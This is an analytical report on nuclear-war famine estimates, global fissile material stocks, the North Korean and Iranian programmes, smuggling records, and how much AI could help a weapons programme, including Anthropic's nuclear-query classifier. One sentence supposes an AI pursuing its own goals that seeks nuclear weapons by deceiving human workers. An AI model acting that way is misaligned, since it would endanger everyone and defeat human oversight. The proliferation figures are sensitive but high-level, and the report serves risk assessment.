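The National Academies assume in all three wars that states use about half of the relevant arsenals. Some warheads would be in reserve or under maintenance, others would fail, and the enemy would destroy some before launch. States would also probably escalate in steps, and might stop before using everything. The committee attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and says the actual numbers could be more than double or less than half of those it uses.

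The committee's scenarios differ from those in Xia and colleagues' famine study mainly in their targets. The committee assumes that states would aim mostly at military sites, so 400 weapons explode in or near cities in the large war in its table, while all 4,400 explode over urban areas in the famine study's 150 Tg case. In the committee's regional war, 20 weapons hit cities, compared with at least 100 in the famine study's scenarios.

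The committee ran no models and did not estimate how any of its war scenarios would affect the climate, but the effect could depend heavily on the targets. The 400 urban weapons in its large war have a combined yield of 88 megatons, compared with 440 megatons in the case that produces 150 Tg of soot. If soot were proportional to urban yield, the large war would produce roughly 30 Tg. In Xia and colleagues' results, 27 Tg leaves 1.4 billion people without food, far fewer than half of humanity.

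The 30 Tg figure could easily be too low. The first few hundred weapons would probably hit the densest districts, which hold the most fuel, while many of the 4,400 would hit places with less to burn. The scenario for a war between India and Pakistan fought with 100-kiloton weapons assumes over four times as much soot per megaton, because the targets are more crowded. At that rate, 88 megatons would produce about 130 Tg, close to the worst case. American and Russian cities are more spread out, and much of the heat from a 500-kiloton weapon would fall on suburbs, so 30 Tg seems closer to the truth than 130 Tg, but nobody can be confident without modelling the fires.

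The same calculation for the regional war gives about 1.3 Tg, a quarter of the smallest amount that Xia and colleagues studied. If India and Pakistan fought the war the committee describes, a global famine would be much less likely than the headline figure of two billion deaths implies.

Military planners might not be able to keep the fires out of cities, however, because so many military targets are close to them. A government that had lost its own cities might also retaliate against the enemy's cities. Fires outside cities could add smoke too, since some bases are in forests. *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* (Salem, 2025) reports that the Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. This makes sense for estimating the typical effects of a war, but researchers need to study the extreme cases to determine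 whether nuclear war could kill most people.

The National Academies list uncertainties at every step. A blast can put out flames or leave smouldering rubble that later starts larger fires. Nobody knows how well collapsed buildings burn, or whether firefighters could do much. The mix of black soot and lighter organic particles affects how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how high it rises. Ecologists have studied slow warming far more than sudden cold, so it is hard to predict how crops and wild plants would respond. The Academies recommend that several research teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

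Fallout was outside the committee's remit, although just over half of the explosions in its large-war scenario happen at or near the ground. Contaminated farmland would worsen the food shortage, and neither this study nor the famine estimates include that loss.

### Whether famine could kill everyone

In the worst case, with 150 Tg of soot, famine would kill more people than the 5.3 billion estimated, because that count stops at the end of the second year and harvests reach their lowest point in the third or fourth. Many of the people still alive after two years would then run out of food. Most countries would already have lost more than three-quarters of their population, and the survivors would have to farm without much of the fuel, fertiliser and machinery that modern agriculture needs.

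The cold could also outlast the smoke. The National Academies cite recent research suggesting that a large enough injection of soot could in effect start an ice age lasting about a century, because spreading snow and ice would reflect more sunlight. They also expect differences between regions to shrink as wars get larger, leaving fewer places of refuge.

But extinction would require the people in every refuge to die. Even in the worst case that Xia and colleagues model, there is enough food for about 1.36 billion people at the end of the second year. If 99% of them died later, more than 13 million would be left. Losses also vary widely by country, with food calories in the second year falling by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, but by 65% in India.

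Australia does best among the large countries. Wheat provides almost half of its calories once trade stops, and simulated wheat harvests fall only slightly or even rise because much of the country is warm. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both would probably receive refugees, and the wheat result comes from a single crop model, so their advantage could be smaller than it looks. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself with crops that tolerate frost. It assumes all trade stops, including with Australia, and leaves out food awaiting export that New Zealanders could eat instead.

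People could also produce food that needs little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood fibre, and protein from microbes that feed on methane or hydrogen. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for a world with 150 Tg of soot in the atmosphere. According to the paper, the results depend on how well industry, energy supplies and trade survive, and on whether bad government policy makes the shortage worse.

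Factories and farms would have to produce such foods on an enormous scale to prevent billions of deaths. Stored food would run out within a year or so, and the war would have destroyed much of the world's industry. Preventing extinction would require only that a few communities produce enough for themselves. Fishing, hardy crops and surviving livestock would help them, and growing conditions would improve as the soot cleared.

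This fits the RAND team's judgement that extinction is unlikely, but the uncertainty in the models does not make the danger negligible. CamxRisk argues that because damage rises faster than cooling, cooling above the estimate would kill more people than an equal shortfall would spare. Still, every published estimate described here leaves some survivors. Even the worst of them would lead to extinction only if the remaining societies also collapsed and nobody anywhere, including in the southern hemisphere, survived a decade or more of cold.

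## Fissile material: how much exists, who holds it and how much would be needed

The largest war that famine researchers have modelled involves 4,400 nuclear weapons exploding over cities. The United States and Russia could come close to that with weapons they already own. Anyone else would have to build most of the weapons, and would first need highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium as fissile material. Natural uranium contains less than 1% U-235, so states build enrichment plants to raise that share.

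### Who holds the world's stocks

The most complete public estimates come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts. According to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025, not counting material that had already been in a running reactor. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. The share is smaller for plutonium because much of it comes from civilian nuclear industries.

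The table gives the IPFM's estimates by state, in tonnes, from an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter.

| State | HEU, total | HEU in or available for weapons | Plutonium, total | Plutonium in or available for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 672 | 193 | 88 |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| France | 29 | 25 | 105 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 | 14 | 3 | 2.9 |
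| Pakistan | 6 | 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| India | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| North Korea | 0.33 to 1.86 | uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Iran | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | in the row below | 0 | 44.4 | 0 |
| Other states | over 4 | 0 | about 3 | 0 |

Russia and the United States hold at least nine-tenths of the material available for weapons. The estimate of Russia's HEU is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way, which is more than all countries other than Russia and the United States own combined. For France, a 2014 analysis supports a weapons stock less than half as large as the one in the table.

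Most of the weapons material is left over from the Cold War. The five oldest nuclear powers stopped making HEU for weapons between 1962 and 1996, and the last of their plutonium-production reactors, in Russia, shut down in 2010. Pakistan still makes both HEU and plutonium for weapons, India makes plutonium, and Israel probably does too. North Korea can produce both.

Efforts to get rid of the surplus have stalled. The United States cancelled its disposal programme in May 2025. That October, Russia formally left an agreement with the United States on disposing of plutonium, so the status of 25 tonnes that it had promised to keep out of military use is now uncertain. France says it will use material from weapons it retired in the 1990s to make new ones as necessary.

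Civilian plutonium matters too, because most mixtures of plutonium isotopes can be used in weapons. According to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*, governments declared about 379 tonnes of it at the end of 2024, five tonnes more than a year earlier. Only about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Euratom does the same job in the European Union and covers France's plutonium.

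The other 232 tonnes belong to the United Kingdom, Russia and the United States, which have promised not to use them for weapons and could make plenty of weapons without them. States with no nuclear weapons had all their HEU and separated plutonium under safeguards at the start of 2025. Some of these states own a lot, including Japan, which has 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, with 8.6 tonnes at home and the rest in the United Kingdom and France. Inspectors could notice if Japan or anyone else removed material, but they could not physically stop it.

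### How much an arsenal would take

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 contained in HEU. Inspectors use it to judge whether a gap in the accounts is large enough to worry about. Real weapons can contain more or less, and many contain both materials.

Multiplying the significant quantity by the number of weapons gives a rough estimate of the material each arsenal would need. The weapons in each row would need either the uranium or the plutonium, not both. The shares assume HEU that is 90% U-235, which is at the lower end of the range for most of the world's stock.

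| Weapons | U-235 | Share of world HEU | Plutonium | Share of world plutonium | Time at North Korea's current HEU capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 kg | 0.002% | 8 kg | 0.001% | 4 weeks |
| 40 | 1 tonne | 0.09% | 0.32 tonnes | 0.06% | 3 years |
| 250 | 6.25 tonnes | 0.6% | 2 tonnes | 0.4% | 19 years |
| 4,400 | 110 tonnes | 10% | 35.2 tonnes | 6% | 330 years |

The table has a row for forty weapons because roughly that many Hiroshima-sized weapons would kill ten million people, at the average deaths per weapon in the smallest modelled war between India and Pakistan. The next two rows match the 2025 India–Pakistan scenario and the war between the United States and Russia. The last column uses an estimate that North Korea's known plants can produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade HEU a year. IPFM's *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports this estimate, which comes from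 VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify arms agreements.

The world has enough fissile material for any of these arsenals, so who owns it matters more than the total. Apart from Russia and the United States, only the United Kingdom, France and Japan have enough for 4,400 weapons, and only if they used their civilian plutonium. A country that began today with plants equal to all of North Korea's would need about two decades to make the HEU for 250 weapons.

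That largely rules out one version of the building route. A new nuclear state, or a group with its own secret plant, could not in any period that matters here produce enough fissile material for a war that kills most of humanity. Three years of production at North Korea's rate would, however, be enough for forty weapons.

Russia and the United States, the two largest nuclear powers, could build many more warheads without producing new fissile material. Their factories and budgets would limit them before their supply of material did. All the material now in or available for weapons comes to about 57,000 significant quantities, compared with the 12,187 warheads that exist.

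China has much less room to add warheads. Its stock amounts to about 870 significant quantities, and it already has around 620 warheads. Zhang (2026) reports on the IPFM's blog that China probably began trial operation of a second breeder reactor in the autumn of 2026. Breeder reactors can produce plutonium efficiently. Russia supplies the fuel for the first reactor and apparently for the second, on terms that legally forbid military use of the material they produce, though China could decide to ignore those terms.

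### Why the material is the main barrier

Making fissile material requires industrial facilities. Enriching uranium takes a large building full of precision machinery that runs for years, with its own power supply and cooling. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and then a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding. Both routes require specialised equipment, a supply of uranium and a trained workforce. AI may help with the engineering, but someone would still have to build and run these facilities.

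Even an experienced company with government support takes years to bring an enrichment plant into operation. China's state nuclear company, which had already built several, began three more in late 2024, and Zhang followed their progress in commercial satellite images. Construction of one, near Lanzhou, lasted from around October 2024 to February 2026. Zhang expects it to begin operating in late 2026 at the earliest and to run normally in 2027.

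A single researcher could date the construction of these plants from photographs of their main buildings and cooling towers. But China was not trying very hard to hide them, so they are better evidence of how slow the industry is than of how easily outsiders would find a secret plant. North Korea and Iran are harder tests of whether outsiders can find one.

### North Korea

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and the agency has since relied on satellite images and other open sources. These were enough for it to spot a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. In June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it was monitoring a building there with features similar to those of a known enrichment plant at Kangson, according to Beyond Parallel, a project on Korea at an American think tank. In March 2026 he said the outside of the building was complete.

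North Korea did not show the plant publicly until 3 June 2026, when Kim Jong Un visited it. Five days later the IAEA said the interior in the official photographs was consistent with the building it had been watching, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026). Outsiders had therefore suspected the building's purpose for at least a year.

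An expert cited by 38 North estimates that the new plant could produce 100 to 200 kg of HEU a year, enough for four to eight weapons by the IAEA's measure. VERTIC's higher estimate of 375 kg a year covers all the known plants. Straight Arrow's *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet* reports VERTIC's view that the new plant could raise the country's capacity by 75%. That implies about 160 kg a year from the new plant alone, which is within the expert's range. Output for weapons could be lower, since North Korea might use some of the capacity to make fuel for a reactor or, later, a submarine.

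Much less is known about how much material North Korea has already made. The IPFM estimates that it had between 330 and 1,860 kg of HEU at the start of 2025. Together with some 40 kg of plutonium, that is between 17 and 72 significant quantities. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has made enough material for at least 90 warheads, including about 60 that already exist, which is above the top of that range. Production has continued since early 2025, and the significant quantity may not match what a North Korean warhead contains, but the gap also shows how rough all these numbers are. Satellites can show that a plant exists and roughly how big it is, but are much less useful for judging how well it has worked.

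North Korea may also have enrichment plants that nobody has publicly identified. VERTIC's estimate covers plants at only two sites, but South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment facilities, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The same article describes a further extension at Yongbyon, which North Korea began building in mid-September 2026. It had finished the exterior by late October.

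Early detection did not stop North Korea's nuclear buildup. Kim Jong Un claims that the country's capacity to make weapons material more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, and 38 North cites an outside analysis that supports his claim. North Korea already has enough warheads to kill ten million people if it could deliver them to large cities.

### Iran

Until June 2025 the IAEA knew Iran's stock in detail, as inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. They found that the stock of uranium enriched up to 60% grew from 274.8 kg on 8 February 2025 to 408.6 kg on 17 May. If all of it was at 60%, Iran added the equivalent of about three significant quantities, or roughly one a month. Material at 60% counts as HEU, although weapon programmes normally use uranium above 90%.

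Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report, describes what followed. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement, because for years it had not fully explained undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but in November Iran declared that agreement void.

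A second war began on 28 February 2026. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that nuclear sites came under attack again. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work had not begun by mid-November.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. They also left the agency unable to verify the condition or whereabouts of 440.9 kg of HEU or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi wrote in November 2026 that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, but he did not say that Iran had done so. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous three months.

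On 12 June 2025, Iran declared an enrichment plant that it said was at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that was among the targets in 2025. Nobody has inspected the plant for 17 months, which shows that the enrichment industry is not always visible.

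Neither side has moved much since. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says the HEU will not leave the country, according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*. He also says Iran's nuclear doctrine has not changed "for now". In late November the head of Iran's nuclear agency said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports.

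At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. If Iran turned all of it into weapons and each killed 270,000 people, about three million would die, which is fewer than ten million. To build more weapons than that, Iran would need working enrichment plants again, and outsiders can't easily tell how soon it could have them.

### Theft and smuggling

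Anyone who stole fissile material would not need an industry to produce it. The IAEA has kept a database of lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material since 1993, and 145 states report to it voluntarily. The database had recorded 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025. The agency considers 359 of them, or nearly 8%, likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only about 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium.

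The database also records 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), and thieves may want the devices for resale or scrap. These sources can make people ill but cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

Trafficking cases with weapons-usable material are rare. The IAEA counted 18 confirmed incidents involving HEU or plutonium between 1993 and 2004. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives a lower count of 12 trafficking cases with enriched uranium and two with plutonium since 1993. The count may have fallen because the agency reclassified some cases. Most seizures were of grams, and a few were of kilograms, the last of which was in 1994.

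Even the larger seizures were far below what a weapon would take by the IAEA's yardstick. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* lists three early ones:

- 1.5 kg of 90% HEU in Russia in May 1992
- 0.1 kg of 50% HEU in Lithuania in May 1993
- 1.8 kg of 36% HEU in Russia in July 1993

Together they contained about 2 kg of U-235, or 8% of one significant quantity. Thieves would need about 19 hauls the size of the first to reach one significant quantity, and about 740 to reach the tonne of U-235 needed for 40 weapons. So even a successful theft larger than any recorded since 1993 would more plausibly lead to one bomb than to an arsenal. One bomb in a crowded city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but it would cause ten million deaths only if it started a larger war.

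The record covers only what governments found and chose to report, so nobody knows how many sales succeeded. The agency describes most traffickers as opportunists with little money or technical skill, but it has seen a few better-organised cases in the past decade, some involving people who had smuggled nuclear or radioactive material before.

The largest suspected loss predates the database. IPFM researchers note that Israel may have illicitly acquired about 300 kg of weapon-grade HEU from the United States in or before 1965. This would be about 11 significant quantities, far more than all the recorded seizures combined. If it happened, the thief was a state with its own weapons programme, very different from the people in the IAEA's records.

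More plutonium may soon leave government stores. The US Department of Energy is negotiating with five companies over nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium (about 2,500 significant quantities), which they could turn into reactor fuel or use in research, according to the IPFM's blog. More than half of recorded thefts happened in transit, rising to almost 70% in the past decade. Those thefts mostly involved industrial and medical radioactive sources, and plutonium would presumably travel under much heavier guard.

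## What AI could add to a nuclear weapons programme

Software cannot enrich uranium, so anyone without fissile material would still have to make it or steal it. AI would matter if it made doing that, or building weapons afterwards, easier, faster or harder to notice. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Michael Aaron Dennis writes that a state that wants nuclear weapons needs fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and a site for building and testing a device.

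AI can directly supply some of what a nuclear weapons programme needs, such as information and calculations, but it can only help people get the rest, such as buildings and uranium. How much AI adds therefore depends on what the programme lacks.

### Is there a secret to keep?

Most of the basic physics is public. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that Manhattan Project scientists knew before their first test that no single secret could stop other countries from building their own bombs. Parts of the engineering were complex, but the scientists had no particular reason to think a determined state would fail at it. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have therefore concentrated on nuclear material.

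In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A paper design is far from a working weapon, but the case suggests that design is not the hardest part of a nuclear weapons programme. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) similarly calls information one "ingredient" of successful proliferation among several.

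AI would add little to a good library if it could offer only public facts. The case for concern depends on AI providing a kind of knowledge beyond those facts.

### Skills that documents do not carry

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building nuclear weapons also takes tacit knowledge, which exists in people and not in words, equations or diagrams. They draw on the history of the weapons' spread and on designers' recollections of their work. They conclude that if all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", because anyone who later wanted them would have to reinvent part of the craft, even with the old documents.

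The two sociologists wrote in The Independent that wartime physicists at first thought the hard part was producing enough material, and that turning it into a bomb would be simple. Future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

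People still disagree about how much this knowledge matters. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, notes that their positions match their interests. For example, a laboratory that wants money to keep its designers has a reason to stress how easily their skills could be lost.

The argument from tacit knowledge is compatible with the view that material is the main barrier, because making the material takes practised skill too. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes getting enough material as the largest technological barrier. For the paper, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, interviewed 32 experts. Several interviewees worried that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make secret enrichment easier, partly by making tacit knowledge more accessible. The interviewees also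 stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

### What an AI tutor could teach

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A good tutor would help a lot with know-how that nobody has yet put into words, because it can answer follow-up questions and suggest why an attempt failed, as an experienced colleague would. It can help much less with skills that people acquire only through repeated hands-on practice with real equipment.

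Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect language models to lower this barrier. In their worst case, frontier models could rival whole teams of weapons designers within a few years. But they concede that the models often have narrow expertise and can be less reliable than human researchers, so people still have to review complex, high-stakes work.

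Reliability matters more here than in most fields. A programmer who gets bad advice can run the program again, but a nuclear programme might lose scarce material or wreck a machine that took months to obtain, and an inexperienced team is the least likely to spot the mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also judges Opus 5 "not close to substituting for" its own research scientists and engineers. That judgement concerns AI research, not weapons work, but it addresses whether a recent model can replace a skilled technical team.

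Past programmes also suggest that access to a technology is not enough. Montgomery expects states to struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, just as weak institutions and missing tacit knowledge slowed their use of earlier equipment. Allison and Herzog, who cite this work, reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who use it well. They compare this with Ukraine's drone racers, who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison works for skill with AI but is weaker for skill with weapons, because the racers had spent years flying real drones, while few people anywhere can practise with weapons material.

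A capable AI tutor therefore weakens the argument from tacit knowledge but does not defeat it. It could stand in for some of the experienced advisers that a new programme lacks, so that the team makes fewer false starts. The team would still need practice and a plant to practise in.

### Purchasing, plant and testing

A programme has to buy specialised equipment, and export controls are meant to stop or expose such purchases. AI can handle office work for a buyer, but the goods still have to cross borders. Allison and Herzog are more concerned about 3D printing and computer-controlled machine tools, which might let a programme make parts it would otherwise have to import. AI could help less experienced staff use these machines. That would make export controls on finished parts less effective, though the programme would still need the machines and suitable raw materials.

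AI helps least with building the industrial plant, which takes even experienced builders more than a year. But a small arsenal needs far less enrichment than a civilian power industry. Shaw and colleagues point out that a plant below normal industrial scale could be enough, and that better technology has made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide.

Better simulation could reduce the need for test explosions, which are among the easiest parts of a programme to detect. Allison and Herzog expect computers to replace more of this testing. But experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026 saw most promise for AI in areas of weapons research with large amounts of data, such as simulations of explosions and of ageing warheads. A state new to nuclear weapons lacks the data that others have gathered over decades of testing and maintaining them, so it would have less reason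 to trust a simulated result.

### What developers and governments have measured

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more about nuclear safeguards than about nuclear capabilities. In April 2024 it began working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers from it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes NNSA official Wendin Smith as saying there was "a national security imperative" to evaluate whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks.

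Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. According to Anthropic, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy low enough to share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, wrote artificial test conversations, and sent the classifier's results to the NNSA, which checked them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports more than 300 test prompts.

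In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These three figures also reveal the make-up of the test. With no false alarms, every error was a missed threat, so:

share of worrying prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

Real traffic is very different from the test, since almost nobody who asks about nuclear subjects is trying to build a weapon. The test also included few harmless prompts, roughly 80 if there were about 300 in all. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no errors on 80 of them. If 100 out of a million nuclear conversations were worrying, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, and at a 1% false alarm rate it would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

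Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught worrying prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic.

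Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says the promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon is security theatre. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is strong if the classifier is meant to protect secret information, but weaker if the worry is tutoring, since a patient teacher could help a weak team using only public material. The larger gap is that the classifier covers only Claude. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers, but anyone can run an openly released model without it.

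System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain little about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but its threat models focus on biology, as do its uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Anthropic kept the four-part heading in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By July, the weapons thresholds in the Opus 5 card covered only chemical and biological weapons, and its table of contents listed no nuclear section.

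*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, evaluates which way models lean in scenarios about proliferation, escalation and arms control. It does not measure how much they could help someone build a weapon.

None of these documents reports a trial of nuclear uplift, and there appears to be no public one. Anthropic's announcement gives no results from the NNSA's year of testing, and the NNSA kept some of the information classified. A public trial would be hard to run because its tasks and results could become secret, as Phillips's paper did. Researchers could use harmless substitutes, such as teaching beginners an unrelated precision craft with and without AI. Without such a trial, outsiders know how well one company's filter recognises nuclear questions, but not how much its models' answers would help a weapons programme.

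The government's own use of frontier models is equally hard to assess. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic and the NNSA had worked for over a year on ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought AI in weapons research might be less risky than AI that advises on whether to launch. Neither account gives any results. Any results would help a state that already has thousands of warheads. Allison and Herzog speculate that AI could one day help established nuclear powers develop weapons that need no fissile material.

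### Who would gain most

States with advanced industry need AI the least. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons that know how to make fissile material and have not built a bomb. Japan also has enough plutonium at home for far more than forty weapons. These states hold back mainly by political choice, and also because others might find out and respond. AI could save them time and let them use a smaller team, which would be easier to keep secret. Of all actors without nuclear weapons today, these states could most plausibly build, within a few years, enough weapons to kill ten million people, and they could do it without AI.

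A state without much industry would gain more knowledge from AI but would still lack the industrial facilities. It would have to buy equipment, train operators and run a large organisation for years while other governments watched. AI could shorten delays caused by inexperience. It would help less with construction, uranium supplies or sanctions, so it seems more likely to turn a failing programme into a slow one than to produce a large arsenal quickly.

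A terrorist group has no territory where it could run an enrichment plant undisturbed, so it would probably have to steal its fissile material. AI advice would then matter only after a theft larger than any that governments have confirmed since 1993, and the likely result would be one weapon. Evidence on such groups is especially limited. Shaw and colleagues deliberately did not examine how far AI might help weak actors get nuclear weapons. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons, but the Opus 5 card describes no nuclear equivalent.

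### If machines could build the factories

All of this assumes that people build the plants. If AI systems could direct robots that build and run factories, a shortage of skilled workers would matter much less. The effect would be larger if the robots could also build more robots and factories, so that output kept growing.

At North Korea's estimated 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, the material for 250 weapons would take about 19 years. Suppose instead that an automated industry started at the same output, c, and doubled it smoothly every year. After t years it would have produced:

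M = c × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

A newcomer whose production of fissile material doubled every year would have enough for 250 weapons in just under four years and enough for 4,400 in just under eight. At a fixed rate of production, 4,400 would take about 330 years. The yearly doubling is invented, but the calculation shows that the case for thinking a newcomer could not build a huge arsenal depends on industry growing at roughly its present pace.

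This would require robots to do precise construction and maintenance with little human help. Supplies of uranium, electricity and specialised parts would have to grow as fast as the plants. Whoever controlled the industry would have to want weapons and go unstopped for years. By the end, the industry would be over 200 times the size of North Korea's, and hard to hide unless the whole economy was growing so fast that one more factory attracted no attention.

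Even in their most extreme scenario, Allison and Herzog put a ceiling on progress because physics and the flow of materials limit what better design can achieve. They also leave out AI systems that pursue their own goals. An AI seeking nuclear weapons for itself would depend on robots more than any government does, because it would otherwise have to persuade or deceive a large human workforce.

Automated industry would probably change existing arsenals first. Russia and the United States have enough fissile material for new warheads but lack the factory capacity to make them, and robots could ease that shortage.

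### AI on the inspectors' side

AI also helps people look for secret nuclear programmes. Commercial satellites photograph much of the world every day, and AI can search far more images than human analysts can. Allison and Herzog describe several other uses. The body that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Intelligence agencies use AI to search trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. A programme that relied on a commercial chatbot would also leave a record with the company that runs it.

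Automatic detection is still difficult when a state disguises a site. Inspectors also adopt new tools slowly, because member states guard their sovereignty and companies their secrets, and every method needs checking. Big improvements have tended to follow failures. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and its discovery led to broader inspection rights in countries that accept them.

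Allison and Herzog built a model of this race, which they describe as a way to structure the problem and not as a forecast. It uses two invented scores, P for technology that helps secret programmes and D for technology that helps detect them:

gap = P − D

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the inspectors begin well ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, while D rises in steps. The chance of detection falls as P rises relative to D, but never below 10%. In the basic version, states start secret programmes at a rate of one every 20 years. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

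| Growth of AI and related tools | Basic version | With large early investment in detection | If easier hiding tempts more states | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited: doubles every 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive: every 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative: every 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 1.44 undetected attempts means a 76% chance of at least one. Early investment in detection works well when AI improves at a moderate pace but does very little in the fastest case. For that case, Allison and Herzog recommend controls on the technology itself and efforts to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons.

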